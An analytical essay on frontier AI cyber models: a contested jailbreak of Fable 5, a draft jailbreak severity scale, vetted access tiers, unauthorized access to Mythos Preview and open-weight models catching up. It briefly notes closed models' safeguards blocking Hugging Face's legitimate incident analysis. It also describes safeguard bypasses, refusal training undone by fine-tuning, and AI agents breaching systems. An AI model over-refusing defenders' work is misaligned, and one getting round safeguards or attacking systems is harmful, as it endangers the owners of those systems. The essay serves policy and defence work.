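The administration argued that Amazon had bypassed the safeguards, the only thing that made Fable 5 safe to sell. Officials told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Officials also objected to Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access.

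Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the results trivial. In its 12 June statement, it described a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a bypass. On 30 June it disclosed that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw in one case. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

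Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had obtained the kind of help defenders need from any AI model, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line". The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* mentions an open letter in which more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated.

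Anthropic has better evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained than the officials who spoke to reporters do. It named the models that it says could do the same, so others can check the claim, while the officials gave no technical details. If eight weaker models can write the same exploit, Fable 5's version gives attackers almost no extra help.

The comparison with weaker models shows that the flaws in the report were easy ones, but not whether the same technique could have led Fable 5 to harder flaws in better-defended software. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos-level models. However, its announcement doesn't describe a test on harder targets, which would answer the administration's main charge.

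Anthropic also understated the failure at first, when its officials told the administration that the finding did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Under the rules Anthropic published in July, the classifiers are meant to block exploit writing, which at least one of the answers contained. Developers should report safeguard failures even when they cause no harm.

The order is poor evidence that the jailbreak was dangerous, because the government had other reasons to act. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic over which organisations it had allowed to use Mythos. Anthropic itself had spent two months saying publicly that models of this class were too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus,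 quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), thought that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition.

### A scale for severity

The two sides had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels are CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

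Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. Capability gain measures how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, and breadth measures how many different offensive tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation is higher when turning the technique into an attack takes less effort and skill. Discoverability is highest for a technique that is already public, and zero for one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential.

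If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum rating. Assessors might raise the rating if one output is dangerous enough by itself, if no fix is available soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others.

Anthropic illustrates the first rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell at that time would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

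The next table scores Amazon's report on the scale twice, once using each side's account of the facts. The scores are the author's own, not Anthropic's or the government's.

| Axis | On Anthropic's account | On the administration's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models did the same | 4: full abilities of Mythos 5 |
| Breadth | Not scored | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | High |
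| Discoverability | Not scored | Medium: found within days, but not published |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

Almost the whole dispute is about the first row. Based on the public evidence, the author rates the technique CJS-0, though there is a reasonable case for CJS-1 until someone has tried it on harder targets. Neither rating would normally justify withdrawing a product from every customer, though a confirmed CJS-4 might. Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures immediately for the most severe class.

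### Who should hold the ruler

An obvious objection to the scale is that Anthropic designed it and will use it to judge its own products. The timing adds to the suspicion. In June the company's main defence was that other models could do everything in Amazon's report, and in July it proposed a scale that gives the lowest possible score if that defence is true.

Anthropic has also disputed jailbreak claims less formally. Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported the company's reply that this was not a real jailbreak, because some of the material had not come from Fable 5 and the rest was general information that was already public. Anthropic may well be right, but it decided what counts as a jailbreak, examined the evidence and announced the conclusion itself,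 with hundreds of millions of users at stake.

The capability-gain rule also has the same weakness as any comparison with the next best model. If available tools include rival models that anyone can jailbreak for a few hundred dollars, every weakness in Grok or Gemini lowers the severity the rule assigns to a similar jailbreak in Fable 5.

Still, the rule is hard to do without. A scale that ignored capability gain would give a jailbreak that reveals textbook material the same score as an equally broad and easy-to-use one that produces zero-days. Developers would then waste time on harmless bypasses and make their classifiers even stricter, which would mostly hurt defenders. Anthropic has also published the draft for criticism, and its partners include Amazon, which reported the jailbreak that started these events. The rule against lowering a score limits one obvious form of abuse, but an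 assessor who wants a low result can still get it by setting the capability gain to zero at the start.

The more practical remedy is to keep the scale but change who scores the jailbreaks. To judge capability gain, someone has to run the jailbreak on difficult targets and compare the results with what the unrestricted model can do. Few outsiders can do this, but AISI and CAISI have both tested models with reduced safeguards. If one of them published a score for each serious jailbreak and named the models it used for comparison, a regulator wouldn't have to choose between a developer's assurance and an anonymous official's alarm. The assessor should also record separately whether the safeguard failed and how much harm the failure could have caused. For Amazon's report, the assessor would have recorded that the safeguard failed but that, as far as anyone has shown, the failure could have caused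 very little harm.

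## Controlling who gets the unrestricted model

An attacker who can't find a jailbreak for the public model could instead seek access to the unrestricted versions that developers keep for vetted security professionals. Someone who steals that access, or lies to get it, avoids the classifiers on the public product.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 are still one model with different safeguards. Fable's customers seem to lose little outside the restricted fields. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

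A developer can tighten or relax such safeguards without training a new model, but the public product depends on protections that were very new when Fable first went on sale. A week before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards.

Models other than Mythos also need an access scheme. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to everyone, scored 67.6% on one of the company's cyber tests without its safeguards. Mythos 5.1, September's restricted model, scored 61.7%. An assessor should therefore ask who can get any of a developer's strong models with reduced safeguards.

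### From Project Glasswing to open applications

Anthropic first limited access to Mythos to organisations it chose itself. In April it announced Project Glasswing with eleven named launch partners, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including more from the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. By then the first members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and repairs were lagging. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

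In October, Anthropic began accepting applications for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2. Glasswing members are moving to the top tier, and an independent researcher with a paid plan can apply for the lowest and expect a decision in about two days. Six months earlier, the company had limited a weaker Mythos model to about 50 organisations.

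In every tier, including the top one, Anthropic prohibits extortion, physical damage, the mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working.

### How an applicant gets in

Suppose a small British firm wants to use Mythos 5.2 to test a water company's pump controllers. The firm has to apply in its own name, because the water company's approval wouldn't cover outside testers. It gives its legal name, address and registration number. The employee who applies needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

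The firm then has to prove that it does this kind of work. A testing accreditation counts, and so does a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for discovering a flaw. A small firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, which makes a front company harder to set up. However, a credit for one flaw is weaker proof of expertise now that AI models can find flaws.

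Anthropic approves organisations for particular types of work, in three tiers. Defense Access, the lowest, is for tasks such as investigating intrusions and confirming reported flaws. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development, for up to 75 people per organisation. Specialized Access adds tests of critical infrastructure, for up to 25 people per organisation. Testing pump controllers probably requires this top tier, where Anthropic reviews every application with the US government and sets no target time for a decision. The firm also needs separate approval to work for clients, who may see only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed.

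Anthropic can't tell from any of this whether the water company has agreed to a particular test. In-house and government testing teams have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic mostly has to trust them. The upper two tiers also require controls on outbound network traffic, which could be a firmer limit if the testers block connections to everything except the agreed target.

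Anthropic enforces some of its security requirements and relies on firms' word for others. Its software won't activate access in a workspace whose API keys break the rules, but a firm only attests that it has run background checks on its staff.

Once the firm is using the model, its data is kept for 30 days by default, as with Fable. But a customer that already has an exemption from this can keep it for internal work, even with the cyber safeguards reduced. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which companies can use Claude, doesn't yet support the human review of automated alerts that the programme normally requires. For now, Anthropic therefore admits only Bedrock customers with an exemption, even though these are the customers whose use it can review least.

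Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. The published rules of Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes don't include the number of applicants refused or users removed, so outsiders can't tell how strict the vetting is in practice.

### OpenAI's and Google's schemes

OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, restricts the choice of model as well as the task. Users in the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, get fewer refusals on several models. Only the higher tier, Daybreak Red, reduces refusals on Astra, the model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity.

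| Tier | Main work it allows | Models with reduced safeguards | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Includes Mythos 5.2 | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Includes Mythos 5.2 | Organisations |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing power grids, flight systems and interbank payments | Includes Mythos 5.2 | Organisations |
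| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, incident response, malware analysis | Includes GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not Astra | Organisations and individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, exploit development | Includes GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval | Organisations |

The schemes differ most for individuals. Anthropic lets a verified researcher use its strongest model for defensive tasks, which helps a maintainer with a difficult flaw but relies on classifiers to keep her to those tasks. If OpenAI's classifiers fail to keep a Blue user to defensive tasks, that user gets help from a weaker model. OpenAI says it is working on extending the Astra reductions to Blue, which would remove most of this difference. OpenAI also has stricter login rules for individuals, who have needed a physical security key since 1 October.

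Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program, launched in September. According to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners gets Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and CodeMender, a tool for finding, verifying and fixing flaws. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* emphasises early access for defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that Fairwind members were the first to get Argon. In November, Kovacs (2026), in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*, reported that Google had opened Carbon to paying developers and businesses.

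### Outsiders reach Mythos Preview

The first known failure came on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly combined that person's access with details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from the AI training company Mercor, and guessed where the model was.

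The evidence of unauthorized access included screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), and the group involved reportedly didn't use the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the company had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems.

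On this account, the weakest point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers. No organisation in Glasswing had to make a mistake, so better vetting of members would not have helped. Keeping an address secret is also no substitute for checking who is using it.

The group still had access two weeks later, when the story came out, and that delay is at least as worrying as the break-in. Monitoring for cyberattacks may have flagged nothing, because these users reportedly weren't attacking anyone. To catch them, Anthropic would have had to check who was connecting as well as what they asked for.

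David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if members of a random online forum could get access, China already had it. That is plausible, but he offered no evidence.

In October, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described AI agents that reportedly reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Reaching business systems is different from reaching a model, but this is another reason to include suppliers in any assessment.

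### Unknown nationalities and stolen logins

In June, Anthropic had to shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. A developer can't enforce a sudden restriction based on a characteristic it has never recorded. The present programme checks the person who applies for an organisation, but its published requirements don't include the nationality of every colleague who gets a seat. If the US government issued the same order today, Anthropic might still have to cut off whole organisations.

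The theft of a vetted organisation's login is harder to deal with, because the thief's requests appear to come from a trusted user. Penetration testers' normal requests look like attacks, so an intruder stands out less in their account than in an ordinary one. Defense Access now requires API keys to expire within seven days, which would probably have shortened the three-week use of a stolen key in one of Anthropic's misuse cases. But a break-in can take only a few hours, so a key with a day left is still useful to a thief.

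Anthropic already bans these keys in the upper two tiers and will ban them in Defense Access from 15 December. It recommends a system that automatically issues short-lived credentials to a customer's software. It will also require logins that resist phishing. These measures should stop most thieves who have only a copied password or key, but they won't stop an intruder who controls a tester's laptop while she is logged in, or a tester who decides to attack someone herself. To stop either of them, the developer has to notice that an approved user's account is being used to attack the wrong target.

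### Who is left out

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A security firm without access may lose clients to one that has it, and a hospital may be left with flaws that hospitals with access have already fixed.

Glasswing deliberately favoured large organisations. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than any regional water company serves. Smaller public bodies got other help. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes credits that US state and local governments can use for public models such as Opus 4.8, but not for Mythos.

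The October rules address part of this complaint. Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure, and open-source maintainers can apply as individuals. Some maintainers are volunteers, though, and may not want to pay for a plan and send a company their passport details to fix software they give away. Lone penetration testers are worse off because individuals can't apply for Red Team Access. A one-person firm can't supply two certified testers, so it needs an accreditation or another accepted proof.

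Organisations in allied countries can be left out, and even those with access depend on decisions in Washington. European banks that Anthropic left out turned to alternatives, and the French company Mistral began developing its own model in response. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 after the June order were American. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cyber and technology sectors over the sudden shutdown. A foreign utility that wants Specialized Access now also has to accept a review involving the US government, and it would be unwise to make the model essential to its defences without having a substitute.

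China is the most extreme case. In April, at a conference in Singapore, a member of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and Anthropic refused. US officials were almost certain that the Chinese government had approved the request, while the Chinese embassy said it did not know of the request and denied any government link. The refusal was reasonable, given the espionage campaign that Anthropic had uncovered the previous September. But Chinese hospitals also need protection from criminals, and the refusal gave them no other way to get it.

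How unfair it is to exclude an organization depends partly on whose code has the flaw. If the Linux Foundation uses Mythos to repair Linux, a hospital in Lyon or Chengdu can install the patch without using the model. But the patch won't fix a program the hospital wrote itself or a firewall it configured badly. For those, the hospital or a contractor has to be able to examine the hospital's systems.

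### A wide or a narrow circle

The argument for wide access is that restricting the model to a small group leaves most defenders without it during the time they have to prepare. Anthropic itself wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing's 200 members would be at most 0.1% of them. Anthropic also expected many rivals to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, a period that is now beginning. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) similarly argues that trusted defenders everywhere need these abilities before attackers use them on a large scale.

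The argument for restricting access to a few users is that each additional user is another way the model could leak. Lindner thought a leak was "bound to happen" with Mythos Preview because thousands of people probably had access through the first 40 companies. The table is based on invented numbers, including a 0.1% chance per year that any given user, independently of the others, has their login stolen or misuses the model.

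| People with access | Chance of at least one case in a year | Average cases per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 5 |
| 200,000 | Almost 100% | 200 |

Two hundred organisations with 25 users each would give 5,000 people access. If the assumed rate is anywhere near right, even a group the size of Glasswing's is too large to rely on nobody leaking. Keeping the group small still matters, because five cases a year do less harm than 200 and investigators can examine each one properly. But the developer also has to limit what a stolen account can do and how long it keeps working.

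Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a way for more people to benefit from the model without controlling it. A security product runs Mythos in the background and gives the customer only a specific result, such as an alert or a suggested patch, so the customer can't ask the model to write an exploit. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a similar programme in which approved partners build its models into their products and services.

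This is probably the best option for a small hospital, which needs the repair more than it needs the model, but attackers could misuse it. Anthropic's scanner is meant for customers' own code, yet anyone can copy open-source code and submit it as their own. A list of flaws in a popular program would be useful to an attacker, even without exploits. Anthropic mentions measures against abuse but doesn't explain how it checks ownership.

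The sensible policy is to provide finished repairs and help with defensive tasks freely, but tightly restrict exploit writing and tests on live critical systems. The current access tiers roughly follow this policy. It is much less clear whether the companies apply them well, because most of the evidence is in their own records.

### What an assessor should ask for

- Refusals in each tier, with the reasons and the applicants' size and country, and how many got in on a later attempt. If a developer refuses almost nobody, its vetting may be a formality. If it refuses mostly small or foreign applicants, the rules may be excluding legitimate defenders.
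- Removals, with the time from the first misuse to the loss of access and who noticed it. A case that came to light through a journalist counts against the monitoring.
- The result of an insider drill, in which an approved tester at a cooperating customer attacks a decoy outside the agreed targets without warning the developer's monitoring staff. The assessor should learn how long it took them to notice and what gave the tester away.
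- The result of the same drill with a stolen login, including how long the login kept working and whether the customer or the developer raised the alarm.
- The share of approved users whose prompts and answers the developer doesn't keep, and who could investigate if one of them lost an account.
- Audits of the controls that customers only attest to, such as background checks and managed devices.
- A list of every supplier and contractor whose staff or systems can reach the model. For Anthropic, this should come with the findings of its investigation into the April access.
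- A demonstration that the developer can cut off one user, one customer or one country within minutes and leave the other defenders connected.

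## Allowing for open-weight models

Some of the models that can now take over a simulated company network are open-weight, so classifiers, account bans and vetting don't restrict the people who download them. An assessor therefore has to estimate how long the protections on closed models will keep an ability from attackers before an unprotected model has it too.

### What a download leaves behind

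Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, so people can run it on their own machines, where Moonshot can't monitor how they use it. Moonshot also can't withdraw their copies the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June.

Refusal training does come with the download, because it is part of the weights. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further and reward it for complying. According to Zhuo and colleagues, a small set of examples can be enough to undo the refusal training. Attackers often don't need to retrain the model at all. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, would help develop exploits as released.

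Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should be harder to reverse, since a user can't unlock a skill the model never learned. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. The loss was modest, and K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor. Zhuo and colleagues had predicted a small effect in February, arguing that many attacks depend on general reasoning about code rather than memorised examples. K3.1 Pro also probably inherited whatever hacking knowledge K3 already had, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained Kimi K3.

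Hardware is a more practical obstacle. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Nathan Lambert points out that weights are useless without good tools and a lot of computing power. According to 4o4-ai's summary of the essay, he roughly estimated that a model the size of Mythos, which he assumed has 8 trillion parameters, would need about 100 high-end chips, costing $10,000 a day in total. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so if the cost grows in proportion to size, running it would cost about $3,500 a day. A successful extortion gang could afford that, though most teenagers could not.

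Attackers can also pay a hosting company by the token, and a host could choose to monitor its customers. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot but exempts purely internal use from this requirement.

### The gap in months and dollars

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models with older closed models from Anthropic.

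| Open-weight model | Match on short tasks | Match on The Last Ones, a cyber range | Estimated cost of a 100-million-token range run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |

The same run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI's headline figure of a four-to-seven-month lag is for the best open model, GLM-5.2, and V4-Pro was further behind on the range. CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind, but that estimate covers five areas of ability, not just hacking.

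The lag was longer on the range than on short tasks, perhaps because a range also requires a model to carry out a plan over hours. AISI couldn't tell whether the open models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they lacked persistence. It treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 71 runs with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, but they help little if it always gets stuck at the same step. A fairer comparison uses tasks that both models always solved. On those, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. These figures use advertised prices, so someone running a private copy would pay a different amount.

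### Kimi K3 and its successor

Kimi K3 came out in July, and AISI and CAISI tested it together before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it well behind the best American models. On The Last Ones, a 32-step range, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, and it completed the range once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

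Irregular's tests support the same conclusion. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* calls the model much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models, but Kimi K3 had no verified solves on FrontierCyber, where GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges.

The government testers also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. They had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the comparison, so the gap in scores overstates the advantage an ordinary criminal would get from a closed model. A criminal who can't get past Fable 5's classifiers may do better with a weaker model that always helps.

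By December, much of that gap had closed. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's newer model with the leading closed model as of June on three new ranges. The table uses figures from Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | Mythos 5, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
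| Small network with baseline protections, attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Similar network with patched machines, attacker starts outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, even without a jailbreak. Moonshot had filtered the training data, yet the model matched one that Anthropic offers only to vetted users. The match may not extend to exploit development, which AISI didn't test and where Kimi K3 had been weakest. Ten attempts are also too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two models, and the tests included no defenders who could respond.

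A successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on the first network and $420 on the second. A small company with antivirus software on every machine should assume that an intruder who gets inside can afford this.

### What the lag buys

Safeguards on closed models give defenders a head start, but its length depends on when each defender gets a comparable model. Moonshot promised to release K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November 2026, and by then some organisations will have had a comparable model for much longer than others.

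| Defender's first access to a Mythos model | Time before K3.1 Pro's weights were due |
|---|---|
| Project Glasswing launch partner, 7 April | About 7 months |
| Organisation added to Glasswing, 2 June | About 5 months |
| Applicant approved in October | About 5 weeks at most |

Suppose a water company has 100 serious flaws and can repair ten a month. It can fix 70 in seven months but only about 11 in five weeks. If it makes no repairs, the safeguards have only postponed the attacks.

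OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability will arrive roughly between January and early April 2027. Faisal reports AISI's forecast that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models during 2027. Before its next annual budget takes effect, a utility with internal defences like Zero Energy's could therefore face a downloadable model that can get through them.

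AISI measured a lag of six to ten months between closed and open models through most of 2025, so the lag shrank before July 2026. Since then it has "broadly held", in AISI's words. K3.1 Pro appeared about four and a half months after Mythos 5. A steady lag offers limited comfort because closed models improved unusually fast in the spring of 2026. In July, AISI couldn't say whether open models would repeat that jump, but at least one has since done so on cyber ranges.

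Lambert expects open models to fall further behind in general ability, but thinks hacking skill may be an exception because a model can learn much of it from public code. The December result fits that view, although it covers only one model.

### Distillation

Open models may stay so close to closed ones partly because of distillation, in which a developer sends a closed model many requests and trains its own model on the replies. This gets around access controls. The closed model's owner can ban the accounts once it notices, but the open model keeps the abilities it gained, and people the owner would never have approved can use them.

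Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a statement the company published in July that distillation takes far less computing power than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones, but not level with them. He doesn't estimate how far behind they would be without it, and his company would gain commercially from a crackdown. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter from the same month, defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique and calls for targeted rules against unlawful copying. Amodei also supports targeted rules, so the dispute is mainly about what counts as unlawful.

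Distillation may work less well for hacking than for other skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain Kimi K3's poor exploit results. A plausible reason is that classifiers on closed models block answers containing exploits, so a developer who trains on those models' answers gets few examples to learn from. If that is right, the classifiers also slow open models' progress in hacking, a benefit that counts of blocked attackers don't include.

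Stopping distillation alone is unlikely to achieve much. Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's gains to much more computing power in the later stages of training, and says it used less cyber data. A developer with enough chips can apparently make substantial progress in cyber capability by improving a model's general skill.

### Whether to publish dangerous weights

The case for restricting or delaying the most capable weights is that publishing them can't be undone. Anthropic could retrain a classifier after Amazon's report, but a developer that finds a serious problem in published weights can only warn people. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that there are options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A developer might, for example, give the weights to national agencies and hospitals three months before everyone else. That would extend a head start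 of four to seven months to one of seven to ten months.

But this works only if every developer at that level waits, and the open-weight models that AISI has found most capable at hacking are Chinese. Banning American companies from using them would not stop criminals from doing so, as Amodei himself points out, and Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that bans invite retaliation. These objections are stronger against a national ban than against a coordinated delay. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find vulnerabilities. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, said that it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested before release, and he accepts that this would need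 China's cooperation.

Supporters of open release can point to Hugging Face, which OpenAI's test models broke into in July. Its staff first tried to analyse the attackers' commands with closed frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how they switched to GLM-5.2 on their own servers, which also kept stolen login details inside the company. The work took hours instead of the usual days. Microsoft's letter, which Google and OpenAI also signed, adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Customers abroad experienced this in the June shutdown of Fable 5. A country without a frontier developer can keep a downloaded model running whatever another government decides.

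The best reply is that GLM-5.2 was good enough. It matched closed models that were four to seven months old, so the episode is evidence for keeping models of that level open, but it is little evidence that defenders need the strongest models' weights as soon as they are ready. Amodei also doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Trusted access could meet some of the same needs, provided the organisation applies before the emergency, since even the fastest approvals take about two days.

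Open models also affect which tasks are worth blocking on closed ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs that American models refused to fix. His argument is sound for bug fixing, where blocking mostly hurts defenders. It is weaker for running an intrusion, because a closed model that is stronger or more reliable would still help an attacker more than an open one.

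Zhuo and colleagues would accept that attackers will have these models and focus on defence. They propose building AI agents that attack, confining them to audited cyber ranges, and using what these agents find to train others that can only defend. This approach is attractive because once a flaw is repaired, no model can exploit it, whoever made the model, and no foreign government has to agree. K3.1 Pro broke into the less protected networks but failed in all 12 attempts on Zero Energy, which supports the emphasis on defence.

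The obvious difficulty is that a small hospital can't rebuild its network in a few months, and GPT-6 Astra has already solved Zero Energy. The attacking agents would also need protection against theft, and outsiders reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Spending on defence is therefore a poor reason to give up on delay, because defenders need time to spend the money. It is too late to delay models at the level of K3.1 Pro, and operators should plan as if every criminal group has one. Developers and governments still have a few months in which deciding to delay models at Astra's level would make a difference.

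## Checking the defences of critical systems

A criminal with enough hardware can run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro unobserved. The water company has only its own network to rely on against such an attacker. Its board needs to know whether that network would keep out an intruder working at a model's speed and, if not, whether anyone would notice the intrusion in time.

### How a water company protects itself

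When suppliers publish patches, the company's staff first have to find out which of their machines need them, which is hard if nobody has kept a complete list. They then rank the patches, because they can't deal with all of them at once. They test the important ones on a spare machine, since a faulty patch can stop the billing system just as an intruder could. They install the patches only after this test, often at night.

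Patches don't help against zero-days or stolen passwords, so the company needs other protections. It can take machines off the internet if nobody outside has to reach them. It can separate the office network from the pump controls, so a stolen office login isn't enough to change the water pressure. Monitoring gives staff a chance to cut off an intruder who gets in anyway, and backups stored out of the intruder's reach let staff rebuild afterwards.

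| Defence | What it does | A check the board can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Removes known flaws | Days from a supplier's patch to its installation, with internet-facing machines counted separately |
| Limiting exposure | Leaves attackers fewer machines to try | A scan from outside, compared with the company's own list |
| Separating networks | Keeps an intruder in the office away from the pumps | A tester with an ordinary office login tries to reach the pump controls |
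| Detection | Lets staff stop an intrusion in progress | An unannounced exercise, timed until staff cut the tester off |
| Recovery | Shortens the outage | A full rebuild from backups, also timed |

A company can pass an audit of its written procedures and still fail every one of these checks.

### Twice as many flaws

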